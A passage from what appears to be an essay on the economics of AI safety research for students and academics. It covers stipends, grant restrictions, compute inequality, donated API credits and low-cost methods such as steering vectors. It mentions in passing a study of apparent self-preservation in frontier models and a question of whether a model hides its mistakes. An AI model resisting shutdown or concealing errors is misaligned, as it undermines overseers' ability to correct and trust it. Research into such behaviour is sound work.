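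At that value, an agent is a bargain at $4 or even $8 an hour, slightly overpriced at $22 and much too expensive at $53. OpenAI's researchers probably cost their employer well over $150 an hour, which would make the higher prices easier to justify. The seven-minute figure depends on people's guesses about a hypothetical trade. It also averages over all the work that OpenAI's researchers delegate, including jobs that agents do well, such as monitoring training runs. The value is probably lower for an open-ended safety question that only a person can judge.

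## How does the advice fare on a small or academic budget?

Most of the calculations so far value a researcher's hour at $150, but a doctoral student may earn less than a tenth of that. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays predoctoral trainees $29,364 a year and new postdocs $63,480, according to its *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends, Tuition/Fees* (2026). These rates are for health research, but students in other fields don't earn much more. The median fellowship at US computer science departments in 2025–26 is $34,000 for nine months, according to the Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support*. FASEB's *Washington Update* puts median pay for US graduate researchers at around $36,000. In the UK, the minimum doctoral stipend for 2026–27 is £21,805, or about £10 an hour, according to UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders*.

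The table converts the US figures to hourly rates, assuming a 40-hour week. The last column applies the break-even rule to the $24 premium for a more convenient GPU service on a $48 job.

| Researcher | Hourly rate | Time the service must save |
|---|---|---|
| NIH predoctoral trainee | $14 | 102 minutes |
| US graduate researcher (median) | $17 | 83 minutes |
| Computer science fellow (median) | $22 | 66 minutes |
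| NIH postdoc, first year | $31 | 47 minutes |
| Researcher at $150 an hour | $150 | 10 minutes |

On top of the stipend, NIH pays up to $16,000 a year towards tuition and $4,750 for related expenses, which would bring the trainee's cost to about $24 an hour. A good student's time may be worth more than that to a project, but $150 an hour is hard to justify.

At these rates, an AI agent can cost more than the researcher time it saves. An Automated Alignment Researcher at $22 an hour costs more per hour than the trainee's stipend. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, delegating one saves the trainee time worth about $19 on average, while the agent costs $66. At $4 an hour, for inference only, the agent costs $12, and delegating still saves money if the trainee spends less than about half an hour checking the work. Running one agent for eight hours every working day would cost about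 $46,000 a year at the higher price, or nearly three-quarters of a new postdoc's stipend.

### Money that can't move

A lab usually can't convert a stipend into API calls, even when that would be a good trade. On training grants, NIH's *Rebudgeting of Funds* allows stipend and tuition money to be used for other purposes only in unusual circumstances and with prior approval. A lab can usually move money into stipends without prior approval. It can also move travel money to any other category, so giving up a conference trip may be an easier way to pay for an experiment than leaving a position unfilled.

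Some grants restrict how researchers buy AI services. In *Guidance on Token Purchases or Subscriptions for Large Language Models*, Zumbach and McGuire (2025) told University of Iowa staff that subscriptions and bulk token purchases count as prepayments, which two categories of grant fund don't allow. They recommended paying for use as it occurs, though they acknowledged that this may cost more. Under that policy, a researcher couldn't use those funds for a $200-a-month coding subscription like the one Boyd Kane used at MATS. Paying for it personally would take about 8% of an NIH trainee's stipend.

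The problem extends beyond one university. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) argues that API services do the same job as traditional computing resources, yet grants are rarely structured to cover them. It notes, though, that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Department of Energy have begun partnerships that give researchers API access through grants.

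*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The title comes from the money and time needed to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Four H100s, which cost $130,000, would take 8 days, while two desktop GPUs costing $4,000 would take 108.

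Renting four H100s for 8 days uses 768 GPU-hours, which cost about $2,300 at $3 an hour. That is $23 for each of the 100 days saved, a good deal even on a student's pay, since few projects can wait that much longer. But a researcher with no cloud budget can't rent them.

A cap on spending also makes each remaining dollar worth more. Suppose a student has $500 left for the year, and the best experiment it could buy is worth $1,500 to the project. Each dollar the student spends on convenience then loses the project three dollars' worth of research, so λ in the break-even rule is 3. To be worth paying, the $24 premium has to save the student about five hours, compared with ten minutes for someone whose time is worth $150 an hour and who has money to spare.

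### Unequal starting points

Academic compute varies a lot by institution and country. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the 90th percentile of research spending at US computing departments with PhD programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Among leading research universities, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in states that qualify for an NSF programme to build research capacity, and $14.9 million elsewhere.

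Researchers outside the US and UK describe even larger differences. A respondent from Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, while a Swiss respondent expected a national system with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a faculty member says that most of the university's PCs are too outdated to run modern deep learning models. Another participant couldn't finish a project on time because they lacked a decent computer and enough storage. None of them was responding to Perez or Kane, but advice to run 32 GPUs instead of 2 is little use to researchers who can't get even two.

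*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a physics paper, says that access to the best AI models could be a substantial burden for junior researchers, and argues that institutions and grants should pay for heavier use of agents. It also warns that poor answers from weaker models waste people's time. A student who can only afford a weaker assistant may therefore lose some of the time the advice is meant to save.

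### Can people without funding do serious work?

Kane once assumed that if MATS rejected him, he could pay for his own experiments from his salary. After attending, he concluded that this was largely impossible and that serious work needs funding. If he and his teammate used their whole MATS compute budget and the extra $3,000 they requested, they spent $13,500 each in 12 weeks, about twice what an NIH trainee earns in that time.

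Kane also admits that his team could have been much more economical, and work in a neighbouring field suggests that researchers can do well with less. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and ranked them by the computing power of the largest set of GPUs each reported. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth had 84% to 90% of the total computing power, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. After adjustment for factors such as topic and year, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations.

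Most of these projects didn't need a large cluster either. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more.

This evidence doesn't fully answer Kane. The study covers accepted papers, so it misses projects abandoned because people couldn't afford them. It also leaves out API bills and the number of hours each GPU ran. The results make it unlikely that good work generally requires a big machine, but someone who wants to do reinforcement learning on a large model will still need a funder.

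### Does the spending get enough scrutiny?

In an online discussion among people interested in effective altruism, Brandon Riggs asked what kind of discovery would justify $50,000 of compute. He supports AI safety research, but worries that a single experiment gets much less scrutiny than a new hire. He pointed out that even $5,000 or $10,000 is comparable to a person's annual donations, or to the cost of saving a life through a highly rated charity.

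One person replied that spending $10,000 on compute is very unlikely to make a worthwhile safety project not worth doing, since the people usually cost far more. This argument is less convincing when the researchers are paid less. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median project length of 123 days among the researchers they surveyed. Over that period, one full-time researcher at $150 an hour costs about $105,000, so $10,000 of compute adds less than 10%. A new NIH postdoc's stipend for the same period is about $21,000, so the compute adds nearly half. A predoctoral trainee's is about $9,900, so the compute roughly doubles the cost.

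The reply also compares the compute bill with the value of the whole project, but the researcher is usually deciding whether to run one more experiment. A project can be well worth its staff costs and still include a $10,000 run that wouldn't change anyone's conclusion. Riggs's request for a reason in advance seems right for runs of that size, but asking for one before a $10 test would take up time worth more than the money it saved.

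### Should donors pay for experiments at all?

Another participant in the discussion would give very little additional philanthropic money to experiments that need compute, because AI companies already run many of them and the participant doesn't expect these experiments to solve the main problem, the "sharp left turn". This is a hypothesised point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. On this view, experiments on today's models can't show what happens after that point. The participant would make an exception for work on aligning AI with the interests of animals.

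The point about duplication is reasonable where an outside team repeats work a company has already published, but weaker where the public needs an independent check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, independent researchers often lack the resources to study training methods as effectively as company researchers. If donors also withdraw, companies will do more of the checking on their own products.

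The argument about the sharp left turn, if correct, applies to empirical safety work at any compute budget. A $10 experiment would be no more useful than a $10,000 one, and the salary of the person running it would be wasted too. Donors who accept the argument should fund theoretical or policy work instead. It gives other donors no reason to pay for researchers but not for their experiments.

### Can anyone afford to check the results?

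Expensive experiments are harder for other people to repeat, and papers often leave out the cost. Hao and colleagues examined 6,517 foundation model papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that only 16.5% stated how many GPUs they used. For 140 papers, the team compared the published number with the one the first author gave in a survey. The first author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases, and fewer in 15%. Respondents suggested that the extra GPUs could have gone to experiments they left out of the final paper.

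Compute reporting is improving, at least in language processing. The share of papers giving both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025, according to Chen, Bao and colleagues. These details still omit failed and exploratory runs. Kane would like papers to declare all their compute, including what was used for the early experiments that led to the main result.

However, a replicator doesn't have to repeat the exploration. If a team spends $9,000 finding the right setup and $1,000 on the final experiment, someone else can check the result for about $1,000. Sometimes the final experiment can also be run with less compute. Khandelwal and colleagues found a way to train Pythia-1B in 72 GPU-days instead of the original 192, using the same training settings. The unreported $9,000 is a bigger problem for a student planning a new project, who reads the paper, budgets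 $1,000 and runs out of money before finding anything.

### What works cheaply

Perez's advice to prompt a model before training one, and to test on a subsample, suits a small budget particularly well because both steps cost little and leave more money for the experiment that turns out to matter.

Interpretability, which Perez's tips exclude, is another good option. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says a newcomer can learn the field alone, with modest compute and quick feedback. He suggests starting with projects of one to five days. Renting one H100 for eight hours a day over five days would cost about $120 at $3 an hour, and many of these projects need less compute.

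One of Nanda's exercises uses GPT-2 Small, which runs on a laptop. The learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, records the model's internal activity on each set, and subtracts the sad average from the happy average. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it writes should make its text happier, and a second model can judge whether it does. The same technique works with more serious traits. For larger models, Nanda points to a free service that gives some access to the internals of a model with 405 billion parameters, so the researcher doesn't have to rent the hardware.

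He also recommends trying the simplest methods first. One project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in frontier models, began by varying prompts and reading the model's reasoning. This explained the behaviour, so the team never needed more complicated tools.

Some open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. In *How much do tokens really cost?*, Wickham (2026) says he kept using one of them, Kimi K3, after Claude Opus 5.5 came out. Opus felt a bit smarter to him, but Kimi was more cost-effective. Several companies host Kimi, so researchers can buy access without owning the GPUs to run it.

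A model that close to the best is good enough for studying a general behaviour such as sycophancy. It doesn't help with questions about a particular closed model, such as whether the newest Claude hides its mistakes, because another company's model was trained differently. Small models are much further behind than the best open ones, and some behaviours may appear only in more capable systems. A lab can test several sizes to see whether a behaviour grows steadily, but this won't reveal one that appears suddenly at a size the lab can't afford.

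A larger budget wouldn't make every experiment possible either. An API normally gives customers a model's outputs but not its weights, so outsiders can't apply most interpretability methods to closed models. They also can't test the more capable systems that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies keep for internal use.

### Where to get credits

ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on shared computers, is the main public source of compute for researchers in the US. It approves small requests for a first project quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. Allen and Taufer report that it has served more than 2,000 institutions, although researchers at leading research universities made up about 71% of users of the national systems between 2014 and 2023. The current award for running ACCESS ends in 2027.

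A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators over two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The centre is still working out how the resource will operate.

Companies also give access directly. *After the Award* (2026), on academic access to frontier AI, lists Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, its Claude plan for scientists, and OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT for academic researchers. Some of the other schemes it lists serve one institution or region, including a Claude credit award at the University of Toronto, Google Cloud grants at Stanford and a computing programme in Connecticut. The amounts can be substantial for an individual. One alignment researcher wrote in late 2024 that he was using $500 to $2,000 of Anthropic research credits a month, compared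 with about $157 of his own money on AI tools.

Applying for credits trades time for money, the reverse of the usual advice, but it often makes sense on low pay. Five hours of an NIH trainee's time is worth about $71, so a five-hour application for $1,000 of credits is worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of success. A full grant proposal is much riskier. NSF funded 19% of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26%, and Allen and Taufer point out that researchers at universities with little administrative support do more of the paperwork themselves.

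Fellowships such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program provide more compute than most students could get from these schemes. The fellowships are competitive, and most last only a few months, so a student may return to a much smaller budget halfway through a line of research.

### Dependence on donated credits

Donated credits come from companies whose models safety researchers may need to criticise. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists an estimated $35,000 of API credits from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025, and $120,000 of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI in 2026. MATS could manage without these gifts, since Google's was worth about half a percent of the roughly $20.9 million in cash donations listed for 2025.

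If an individual researcher has no compute budget beyond one company's credits, the company can end the project by not renewing them. The researcher may therefore hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company, even if it has never asked for favourable treatment. Public computing time reduces this risk, but it doesn't necessarily include access to the closed model the researcher wants to test.

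Credits also influence what people study. A researcher with free access to Claude and no money for GPUs will tend to choose questions they can answer through Claude's API, and the results may apply only to Claude models. Repeating the main test on another model is a partial remedy. With 1,000 examples of the size used earlier, this would cost about $14 even at the price of Claude Opus 5.5.
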